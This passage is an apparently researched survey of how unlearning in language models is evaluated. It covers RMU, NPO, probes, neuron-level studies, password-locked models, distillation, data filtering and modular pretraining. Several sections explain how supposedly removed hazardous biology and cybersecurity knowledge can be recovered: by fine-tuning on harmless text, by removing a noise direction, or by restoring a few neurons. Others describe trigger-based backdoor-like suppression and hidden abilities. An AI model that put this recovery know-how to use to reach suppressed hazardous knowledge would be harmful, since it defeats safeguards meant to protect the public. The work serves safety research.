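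Later work often examines these neighbouring subjects separately. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports both accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target and the overall change in general skills. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, finds that LoRA generally preserves performance on ten broad benchmarks. The choice of method has a larger effect on neighbouring knowledge. Applying NPO to all the weights suppresses the target most strongly, but a gentler method with LoRA preserves the most neighbouring knowledge.

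Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's language ability. In *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), gradient ascent could beat every other method on MMLU even though the model had become very bad at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. In Xu and colleagues' results, Yi-6B scored 72.9% on CommonsenseQA and 37.5% on GSM8K after 100 rounds of NPO, close to its original 73.1% and 39.6%. But its perplexity on the retain set, the text it was supposed to keep, had risen from 7.8 to about 1,111. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so the model had become far worse at predicting that text.

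### Damage that does go with deeper forgetting

Making a model forget a fact thoroughly sometimes removes other knowledge too. A model that has forgotten a person's nationality may still infer it from their birthplace and their parents' citizenship, so preventing the inference means removing some of those facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests this on Gemma-4-31B-Base. Extending a form of NPO from the target facts to all the facts that support them raised the model's score for thorough forgetting from 0.387 to 0.999, but lowered its score for preserving nearby knowledge from 0.926 to 0.196.

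Much of that damage was avoidable. When the method targeted only a minimal set of supporting facts, just enough to block inference of the target fact, the score for nearby knowledge recovered to 0.844. The forgetting score fell to 0.583, still higher than when the method targeted the target facts alone. Forgetting facts that a model can infer still involves some loss of nearby knowledge, but the size of that loss depends on how precisely a method selects what to unlearn.

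A drop in general skills is good evidence that a model has lost the target knowledge only if the drop is much more likely when the knowledge is gone than when it is hidden. But such drops are common in both cases, because a method can hide knowledge by blocking much more than the target or by breaking the model so that it can't use the knowledge it still contains. A drop is therefore weak evidence of removal, just as the lack of one is weak evidence that the knowledge is hidden.

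## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can record what it computes on the way to an answer and look for the target knowledge there, instead of relying on its answers. This can show whether a method hides knowledge, and how. But the tools for looking inside a model also make errors.

### How a probe works, and how it fails

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose the question is whether an unlearned model can still tell true statements about viruses from false ones. The researcher runs the model on many such statements, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

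p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the number b. The researcher keeps some statements back and measures the probe's accuracy on those. The language model itself does not change.

A probe can miss knowledge stored in the model's weights. Activations contain only what the model has computed from the current text, a tiny part of what its weights could produce. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact, the fact never reaches the activations, and even a perfect probe will find nothing. A probe may also be too simple to decode information that is in the activations.

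A probe can also score well when the model lacks the knowledge, because the probe itself is trained on questions and their answers. With enough adjustable numbers, it can learn that correct options tend to be longer, or pick up facts from the training questions that help with the others. The activations also contain information about the question itself, which often narrows down the answer. Testers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a model that was never trained. If a probe scores 45% on the unlearned model and 40% on the never-trained one, only the five-point difference is evidence of surviving knowledge, not the full 20 points above the 25% that guessing would give.

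Probes can miss knowledge that a model still has, as they did with RMU. Li and colleagues attached linear probes to the layers of their RMU model and recovered little of the hazardous knowledge. But when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ten harmless texts, it regained about 92% of its lost accuracy on hazardous biology. The knowledge was still in the weights, but those probes could not detect it in the activations.

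### Clearing the noise from RMU

A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, offers an explanation. The researchers ran Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on the same hazardous prompts and compared their activations layer by layer. The activations were similar until the start of layer 8, where RMU's loss applies. The RMU model's activations then suddenly became much larger and pointed in a different direction. In effect, the model had learned to add a large, meaningless vector whenever the text was about hazardous biology or cybersecurity.

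Adding a vector can greatly weaken the rest of the signal without erasing it, because models like Zephyr rescale their activations before each layer uses them. Suppose the added vector is ten times as long as the usual activations and at right angles to them. After rescaling, the usual signal has about a tenth of its normal strength. The later layers then receive little of that signal and may never retrieve the facts that a probe is meant to detect.

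To find the direction of the noise, the researchers averaged each model's activations over a set of hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then removed both directions from the RMU model's activations. For a direction r of length 1 and an activation vector h, the corrected vector is

h′ = h − (r · h) r

which has no component left along r.

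The corrected activations looked much more like the original model's, and the model mostly produced fluent text instead of gibberish. It recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. Based on Li and colleagues' scores for Zephyr, accuracy would rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

Fluency came back more fully than knowledge. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one, while the RMU model printed mostly blank lines. With the noise removed, the RMU model wrote clearly that no such mutation was known. This fits the independent analysis of six Llama models, where removing a single direction often restored the correct answer letter without sound reasoning.

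The researchers concluded that RMU works partly at a "deep" level, where knowledge stays inaccessible even without the noise. They suspected that RMU had turned neurons that once helped with hazardous text into sources of noise, so they no longer helped, but preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive. For biology, Łucki and colleagues' result suggests that most of this "deep" knowledge was also still in the model, since fine-tuning recovered 92% of the lost performance and clearing the noise only 71%. The amount recovered by clearing the noise is therefore a minimum for what the weights still hold.

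### Answers that the last stage ignores

A model could also work out the answer and then fail to use it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, from September 2026, analyses this possibility. The last stage of a language model multiplies the final activations by a matrix W, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two words probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If moving the activations along some direction v raises all the scores equally, information stored along v cannot affect the output.

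The theorem measures how close a direction comes to this ideal with a number ε, the largest amount by which any word's score departs from the common shift. It then gives two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

S is the sensitive answer, R the activations, Z the next word, and C the text so far. For each possible answer, μ is the average position of the activations along v, and τ² is the variance around that average. N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ follows a bell curve.

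Suppose μ follows a bell curve with variance 4, the scatter has variance 1, and ε is 0.01. The activations then contain at least 1.16 bits of information about the answer, while the next word adds at most 0.0006 bits to what the text already contains. If ε is zero, the next word adds nothing, however much information the activations contain.

These bounds rest on assumptions that fit real models badly. The theorem requires the scatter to follow a bell curve and to be independent of both the text and the answer. But a language model computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so any variation in them depends on the text. The theorem describes an idealised network with random noise added. The first bound is also uninformative for a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as one of four dates, because the entropy power is then zero.

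The two bounds also measure different things. The first includes any information the question reveals, while the second counts only what the next word adds to the text so far. After reading a question about a Kuwaiti author, even a model never trained on the forget set has some information about the author's birthplace in its activations. So a wide gap between the bounds would not show that a model had kept anything from the forget set.

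The point about ignored directions does not depend on the theorem, but experiments are needed to show whether unlearning uses those directions. RMU, for example, cannot work by making the last stage less sensitive, because it does not change that stage.

For each layer, the researchers trained a new copy of the model's last stage to produce answers from that layer's activations. They trained each copy on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. Each model had unlearned hazardous biology, TOFU's fictional authors, or a collection of BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark.

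On TOFU, these generative probes recovered more information than appeared in the output of almost every unlearned model. The models that had unlearned news repeated almost none of the articles word for word, but the probes recovered substantial passages from several layers. In one case, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for a party held in 2005, while the probes at layer 28 of all three gave the correct year.

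RMU no longer did well on this test. It had the lowest multiple-choice score on hazardous biology of the methods compared, 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but the generative probes recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the SimNPO or NPO models. The researchers argue that unlearning can spoil a multiple-choice answer by disturbing how the model ranks a few letters at one position, while a longer answer remains readable.

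However, a generative probe could learn much of the task itself. The researchers call theirs lightweight, but for Zephyr-7B it has about 131 million weights. A random split of TOFU's 400 questions would also put roughly 16 of the 20 questions about each author into the training set, and some of those help answer the rest. All three probes that gave 2005 had trained on the same examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate successes. The main results compare the unlearned models with the original but not with a never-trained model, so it is hard to say how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned models' own weights.

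The researchers also turned the probe into a training tool. Their method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), repeatedly finds the best probe for the current model and then changes the model to make that probe fail:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss − β × (average loss of the best probes)

They compared it with NPO and with a version of NPO that uses SAM. After unlearning the news articles, they fine-tuned each model on a small part of the forget set. Higher scores mean that the model reproduced more:

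| Model | Verbatim text, before | Verbatim text, after | Facts, before | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After fine-tuning, the PARS model reproduced about 35% less verbatim text than the SAM model. (The paper reports a 61% reduction, which does not match its own scores.) On TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after fine-tuning. PARS makes some knowledge harder to recover, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that knowledge is gone when the developer has trained the model to make probes fail. That training rewards any change that stops this kind of probe from finding the information, including moving it somewhere else in the model.

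### Twenty-three models, neuron by neuron

Probes summarise thousands of activations, but in November 2026 two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, looked at individual neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. When the model processes a word, each neuron produces one number, its activation. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

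Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated subjects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that a neuron makes more sense if we also look at the vector it adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the software is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

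The "John" neuron is also a small example of entanglement, because switching it off to weaken a model's knowledge of hacking tools could affect the model's answer to a question about the Bible.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applied this approach to public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material, comparing each neuron with the same neuron before unlearning. It concluded that most of the methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The detailed figures here come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an account of the research by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

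Shone and Dunlap first rescored the models without the letters A to D, comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. Some models had scored close to 25% on the usual test. But in 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

This is more knowledge than "most" suggests, because some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model scored 44%, as Zephyr did on these questions, and guessed whenever it did not know, about two in five of its correct answers were lucky. A model that had lost nothing would then rank the right answer first on only about 68% of the questions it had answered correctly, assuming its luck did not carry over to the new format. However, correct options may read more naturally than wrong ones, which would let even a never-trained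 model do better than 25%.

The researchers found two main ways in which the models hid answers.

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains some trigger. In one group of models, cybersecurity text acts as the trigger and sets off changes that disrupt the rest of the computation. This disruption closely resembles the noise in the RMU model. The methods that look most successful on the usual test produce models in this group, as one would expect, since a model whose computation breaks down can do no better than guess.

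Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR seem to compute the answer about halfway through their layers, then suppress it shortly before the output. Unlearning caused this suppression partly by amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text. Their activations rose to between 3 and 50 times the earlier level, and to hundreds of times in TAR. One would expect gradient ascent and NPO to suppress the answer near the output, given their loss functions.

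The researchers then tried to undo the changes. In several of the unlearned models, returning only a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

With two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activations along one common direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

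Those figures also help interpret the other nine models, which did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions. The K-FADE and CUT models scored below half before the correction, so they are probably among the nine, yet they still had most of the answers. In the rest of the nine, a low ranking could mean that the knowledge was removed or that access to it was disrupted more thoroughly. A cybersecurity answer is cybersecurity text, so a trigger can disrupt the ranking test as well as the choice of a letter. The study is therefore good evidence of suppression in more than 14 models, but the low rankings don't reliably show that any model lost the knowledge.

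A model that loses a fact, by contrast, can still give a plausible wrong answer. In the companion work, according to 新智元, researchers interfered with the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues, rather than producing gibberish or refusing to answer.

### Revealing the knowledge or putting it back?

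Restoring a neuron copies something from the original model, so a sceptic could say that the researchers put the knowledge back themselves. The amount of copied material doesn't rule this out. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each neuron adds a vector of 4,096 numbers, so restoring forty neurons would bring back more than 160,000 numbers. The correct answer letters for all 1,987 cybersecurity questions take fewer than 4,000 bits, so the restored neurons could in principle have held every answer.

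The restored neurons are still unlikely to have held all the answers. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete the fact. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so different facts should involve different neurons. If restoring a few dozen neurons brings back answers to many unrelated questions, most of what the model needs for each answer must have survived elsewhere in its weights.

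The restored neurons may still have supplied some of the missing knowledge, and the 2024 note on RMU suggests how. Suppose a neuron once helped with questions about viruses, and unlearning turned it into a source of noise. Restoring it stops the noise and also brings back its old contribution, so either could explain a higher score. Researchers could separate the two effects by switching the neuron off, which stops the noise without restoring the contribution. They could also use half of the questions to choose which neurons to restore and test the model on the other half, or copy the same neurons into a never-trained model to see whether it can then answer any of the questions.

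Removing a direction is more convincing evidence because it only takes something away. The removal is the same for every question, so it cannot supply hundreds of separate answers, just as the filler text that Jang and colleagues put before their questions could not. The researchers in the RMU experiment needed the original model to find the direction. Someone with only the unlearned model would have to find it another way, which makes recovery harder, but the answers would still come from the unlearned model.

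The position of the change in the network may also affect how long it lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the robustness of unlearning depended strongly on how researchers chose which components to train. Blocking recall near the output leaves its earlier steps in place, and ordinary fine-tuning can expose them again.

### Small networks with readable weights

Researchers can read a fact directly from the weights of some very small networks, but not from those of a language model. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 true-or-false inputs in four groups of four, and the network should answer yes if all the inputs in at least one group are true. Each group, called a clause, represents one piece of knowledge.

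After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. "Positive" neurons have large weights for the inputs of the clauses they detect, and "negative" neurons suppress false alarms. A researcher can therefore check the weights to see whether a clause is still there, without training a probe that might learn the clause on its own.

Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make the networks forget one clause. The first was gradient ascent. For the second, a task vector, they trained a copy of the network to be better at the target clause, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original. The third was distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate the original using only data without the target. For all three, they chose settings at which the network never recognised the target clause but could still recognise the others.

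They then measured how far the weights for the clause had turned, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. They also fine-tuned the networks on the other clauses only, for up to 60 passes through the data, and counted the target as recovered once the network detected it 80% of the time:

| Method | Change in positive neurons | Runs that recovered the target | Median passes, when recovered |
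|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | – |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised the clause, but the weights that encoded it had barely changed direction, so the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed. The recovery test, which trains the network on something else, would have missed this in more than half of the runs. Even here, failing to recover knowledge this way was poor evidence that it was gone.

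The recovery score counts only correct detections, so a network that answered yes to everything would also pass. But the distilled networks never passed after the same kind of fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that the others passed simply by answering yes more often.

The change of 1.013 after distillation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student that starts from fresh random weights can store the same clause in different neurons. Comparing its neurons one by one with the original's would then give a value near 1 even if nothing were missing. The failed recovery, together with the target's absence from the student's training data, is better evidence.

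Kodama and colleagues also asked how training on other clauses could bring back the target. Fine-tuning might have changed the weights at random until it broke a fragile block, or it might have reversed the unlearning. For each neuron and clause, they calculated what fraction of the weight change during recovery lay along the same line as the change during unlearning. After unlearning with a task vector, the average was between 0.96 and 1.00, whereas random movement in four dimensions would give about 0.42. Fine-tuning was therefore reversing the unlearning, although nobody had copied anything back from the original network and the fine-tuning data did not include the target.

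These networks are far simpler than a language model, and a clause is much more clearly defined than a fact about viruses. But both kinds of unlearned network kept their other clauses, even though those unlearned with gradient ascent still held the target and the distilled ones had apparently lost it. A tester who saw only that the other clauses were intact could not have told whether the target was gone.

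## Models whose contents are known in advance

Kodama and colleagues could read a clause directly from the weights of their small networks. Nobody can do that for virology in a language model, but researchers can build a model so that they know beforehand whether it has the target knowledge, then run the usual tests on it. The results show whether a test misses knowledge the model has or gives a false positive when the model lacks it. Tests on Zephyr cannot reveal either error, because nobody knows what the right result would be.

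Deeb and Roger tested models with known contents on a small scale. They hid invented birthdays in half of a network's layers, and they also tested a model that had never seen the birthdays. Other researchers have since built larger models of both kinds. Their results also bear on the argument from intact general skills, because even one model that lacks the knowledge but keeps its skills shows that the argument can fail.

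### An ability behind a password

A password-locked model has an ability but shows it only when the prompt contains a particular password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models for four main tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU questions. For programming, they did the following:

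1. They fine-tuned Deepseek-7B-Coder, an open model that is good at programming, on solutions written by GPT-4. This gave them a strong model.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, to imitate the strong model's solutions. This gave them a weak model, which attempts the problems but writes poor programs.
3. They trained another copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to produce the strong model's solutions when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's solutions when it did not.

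Without the password, the locked model appears to be bad at programming. The ability to program well is certainly in its weights, because the password brings it back.

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

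This result helps testers check for skills, which are hard to check with the held-out recovery test because fine-tuning might teach them again. Fine-tuning on a single program cannot teach a model to program, so a tester can look for a hidden ability by fine-tuning on too little data to teach it.

Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were not very effective.

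The same models show how a test can miss an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations by Llama 7B, which makes many mistakes, performance often stayed far below its level with the password, however many demonstrations they used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked worse for mathematics, because the weak model was so bad at it that a locked model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The ability was there every time, so a failed attempt at recovery may be due more to the quality of the examples than to the model.

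Most of these locks came from fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially. The researchers tested whether this made the models unusually easy to unlock by training small models to apply simple functions to short lists of digits. Some models learned the functions first and were locked later, while others had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number.

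Abilities may be harder to recover from real unlearned models than from any of these password-locked models, because unlearning can block an ability in a more complicated way than a password does. The strong model was also trained specifically on each task, which may have made good answers easier to recover. The researchers did not try to make their locks resist fine-tuning, as a developer might.

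### Two models that behave alike

Someone who knows the password can still tell a locked model from one that lacks the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed almost all of the difference in behavior, then checked whether the weights still differed.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. Korean was the knowledge to be removed, so the English-only model served as an example of a model that had never learned it. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until it gave nearly the same probabilities as the English-only model on texts in both languages.

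This is distillation, with the English-only model as the teacher and the bilingual one as the student. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each position in a text is

divergence = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the teacher's probability for the next word w, Q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher gives two words 50% each and the student gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. In the experiment it fell close to zero.

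Lee and colleagues gave the same training to a student that started from random weights. They then had three models with nearly identical outputs: the English-only teacher, the formerly bilingual student and the fresh student. They fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and took the best result. The formerly bilingual student learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models kept addition and subtraction and the target ability was multiplication and division.

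All three models were given the same Korean text and had the same general skills beforehand, so the head start must have come from something in the weights that survived from the original training. The head start does not show how much Korean survived, and what did survive could include fairly basic things, such as how Korean characters combine.

Two models can thus give nearly the same answers on the target and everything else, and still differ in what they contain. No test of general skills could have distinguished these models, because their skills matched. Neither could a comparison of their outputs with those of a never-trained model. This is a problem for tests such as TOFU's Forget Quality, because the bilingual student would have scored almost perfectly on a test of that kind. An unusual prompt might still have distinguished the models, since the training matched their outputs only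 on ordinary text.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

A developer rarely has a model to copy that was never trained on the material to be unlearned. Lee and colleagues therefore used as teachers models that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or maximum entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words when it reads forget-set text. After unlearning alone, the models quickly relearned Korean or multiplication. Students that started from random weights and copied the unlearned models relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data.

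The student learns only from the teacher's outputs. If a block keeps Korean out of those outputs, the student learns to behave like a model without Korean and doesn't acquire the teacher's hidden knowledge. But any knowledge that still affects the outputs can pass to the student. This may be why distillation worked less well after RMU than after MaxEnt in the arithmetic experiment. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the problems it was supposed to lose and 62% of those it was supposed to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

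Starting from random weights means repeating much of the work of pretraining. Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

student's weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a random number about 6% as large as a typical starting weight. Distillation then repairs the damage until the student reaches at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once. A larger α makes relearning slower but means the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

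The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. For a test on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, the researchers set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Shrinking alone removes no information, so the model must have lost any missing knowledge during the repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

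UNDO made this model slower to relearn, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between general skills and resistance to relearning. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short. In their clear successes, students kept their skills and relearned almost as slowly as a never-trained model, but those results come from small models with broad, artificial targets.

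### Models that never read the biology

The surest way to get a model without hazardous biology is never to train it on any. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of Zephyr. They pretrained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology, using 550 billion tokens for each. The full filter has three steps:

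1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, lists key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the training data.
3. A small classifier, which had learned from documents labelled by experts and by a language model, reads the others and decides which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. A little of the remaining text was repeated in the filtered models' training so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

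Before testing the models, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model could therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. So they made two stricter tests. One drops every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868 questions. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

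On the second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers found no overall loss in unrelated skills on the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. In these models, intact general skills did not mean that knowledge of hazardous biology was still there but hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that redirects a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, even though only the circuit-broken models had been trained on the hazardous biology. A lower score on hazardous questions therefore does not mean that more of the knowledge has been removed.

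The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than the circuit-broken ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors. They put the improvement over earlier safeguards at more than a factor of ten. A filtered model can still learn biology from biology papers, but its resistance means that an attacker has to teach it the subject rather than uncover knowledge it already has.

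They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The experiment by Łucki and colleagues, in which ten harmless texts restored most of the RMU model's knowledge of hazardous biology, lacked this comparison. Although the models are different, the result supports their interpretation that harmless text brings back this knowledge only when a model already has some.

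### False alarms

Results from the filtered models also made some tests look unreliable. In one attack, O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to the activations that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change when the model answered other questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even against filtered models. It did not work when they scored each answer separately, so they suspect the change gave the models general tricks for choosing between options.

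The researchers also tried to make the filtered models more ignorant by training them on invented documents full of false biology, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. Because false statements cannot teach true facts, the researchers again suspect that the models had learned to exploit the form of the questions.

These false alarms affect how strongly earlier WMDP results count as evidence. The stricter version left out 405 of the public biology test's 1,273 questions. A model that got all 405 right through shortcuts and guessed on the rest would score about 49% on the full test. The RMU model's 61.6% after fine-tuning on ten harmless texts is well above that, and so is the 57.3% that Jang and colleagues got from the ELM model with filler text. A score in the forties would be much weaker evidence of hidden biology knowledge, even if the prompt or fine-tuning text contained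 no biology.

The filtered models are imperfect examples of models that lack hazardous knowledge. Documents with only one of the listed terms stayed in the training data, so some hazardous biology may have got through. The models are also weak for their size, because the researchers aimed only for the unfiltered one to reach 50% on the public biology test. A filtered model can still use hazardous information in the prompt.

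Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them produce it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, while a general tendency can arise without any particular document.

### Confining knowledge to a few weights

Filtering depends on deciding correctly which documents to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. The paper's own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains the model on all the documents but confines the target knowledge to a few weights that the developer deletes afterwards.

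In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. In each layer they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. What happened in training depended on the label of the text:

- When an article had the label "biology", training changed only the reserved weights.
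- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- For all remaining articles, every weight took part and training could change any of them.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

An article about medicine may contain a lot of biology, and the third rule doesn't keep that biology out of the general weights, but much of it probably ends up in the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. When they left the label off 144 million tokens of Spanish, the general weights learned only as much Spanish as ordinary training would have taught them from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of that amount. Once the reserved weights had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mainly changed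 those weights.

To test how thoroughly the biology had gone, the researchers fine-tuned several models on a mixture of half biology and half other text. They counted how long each took to predict biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
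| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models had to learn most of their biology for the first time. The RMU model reached the same level with about a seventh of the text, which is strong evidence that it still had much of its biology. The SGTM model took as long as the more strictly filtered model, but this may be partly because it was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models that were equally good on general text, its later progress matched that of the model whose filter removed only biology articles.

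The effect on other subjects depended on how close they were to biology. On culture, geography and history, the filtered models did better than the model trained on everything, because they used the same amount of compute on fewer subjects. SGTM did slightly worse, a loss equivalent to 5% of the training compute in one part of the paper and 6% in another. But leaving out only the biology articles made a model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Entanglement therefore exists even when a model never learns the target, and it mainly harms knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

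### Modules that a developer can delete

SGTM and filtering each remove one chosen body of knowledge. A developer might want a model with virology for a vetted laboratory and one without it for everybody else, and pretraining a separate model for every kind of customer would be too expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which can produce many such versions from one training run. The research company AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic, and published the work in July 2026. It works like this:

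1. **Adding modules.** The developer adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. These groups are the modules, and the rest of the model is the core.
2. **General text.** The core makes the predictions and learns from them. In some batches, one randomly chosen module takes part too, so that the core learns to work whether or not a module is on.
3. **Restricted text.** When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only from some of these batches.
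4. **Deletion.** After training, the developer switches off the modules that a particular customer should not have.

The part of each layer that contains the modules computes

output = core(h) + Σ mᵢ × moduleᵢ(h)

where h is the incoming activations and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations.

The third step determines how much virology knowledge remains after the module is deleted. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the main experiment with real data, training updated them on about half of the virology batches. Deleting the module therefore does not guarantee that it removes the knowledge, so Roland and colleagues had to test this by comparing GRAM with filtered models.

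### Measuring loss in training time

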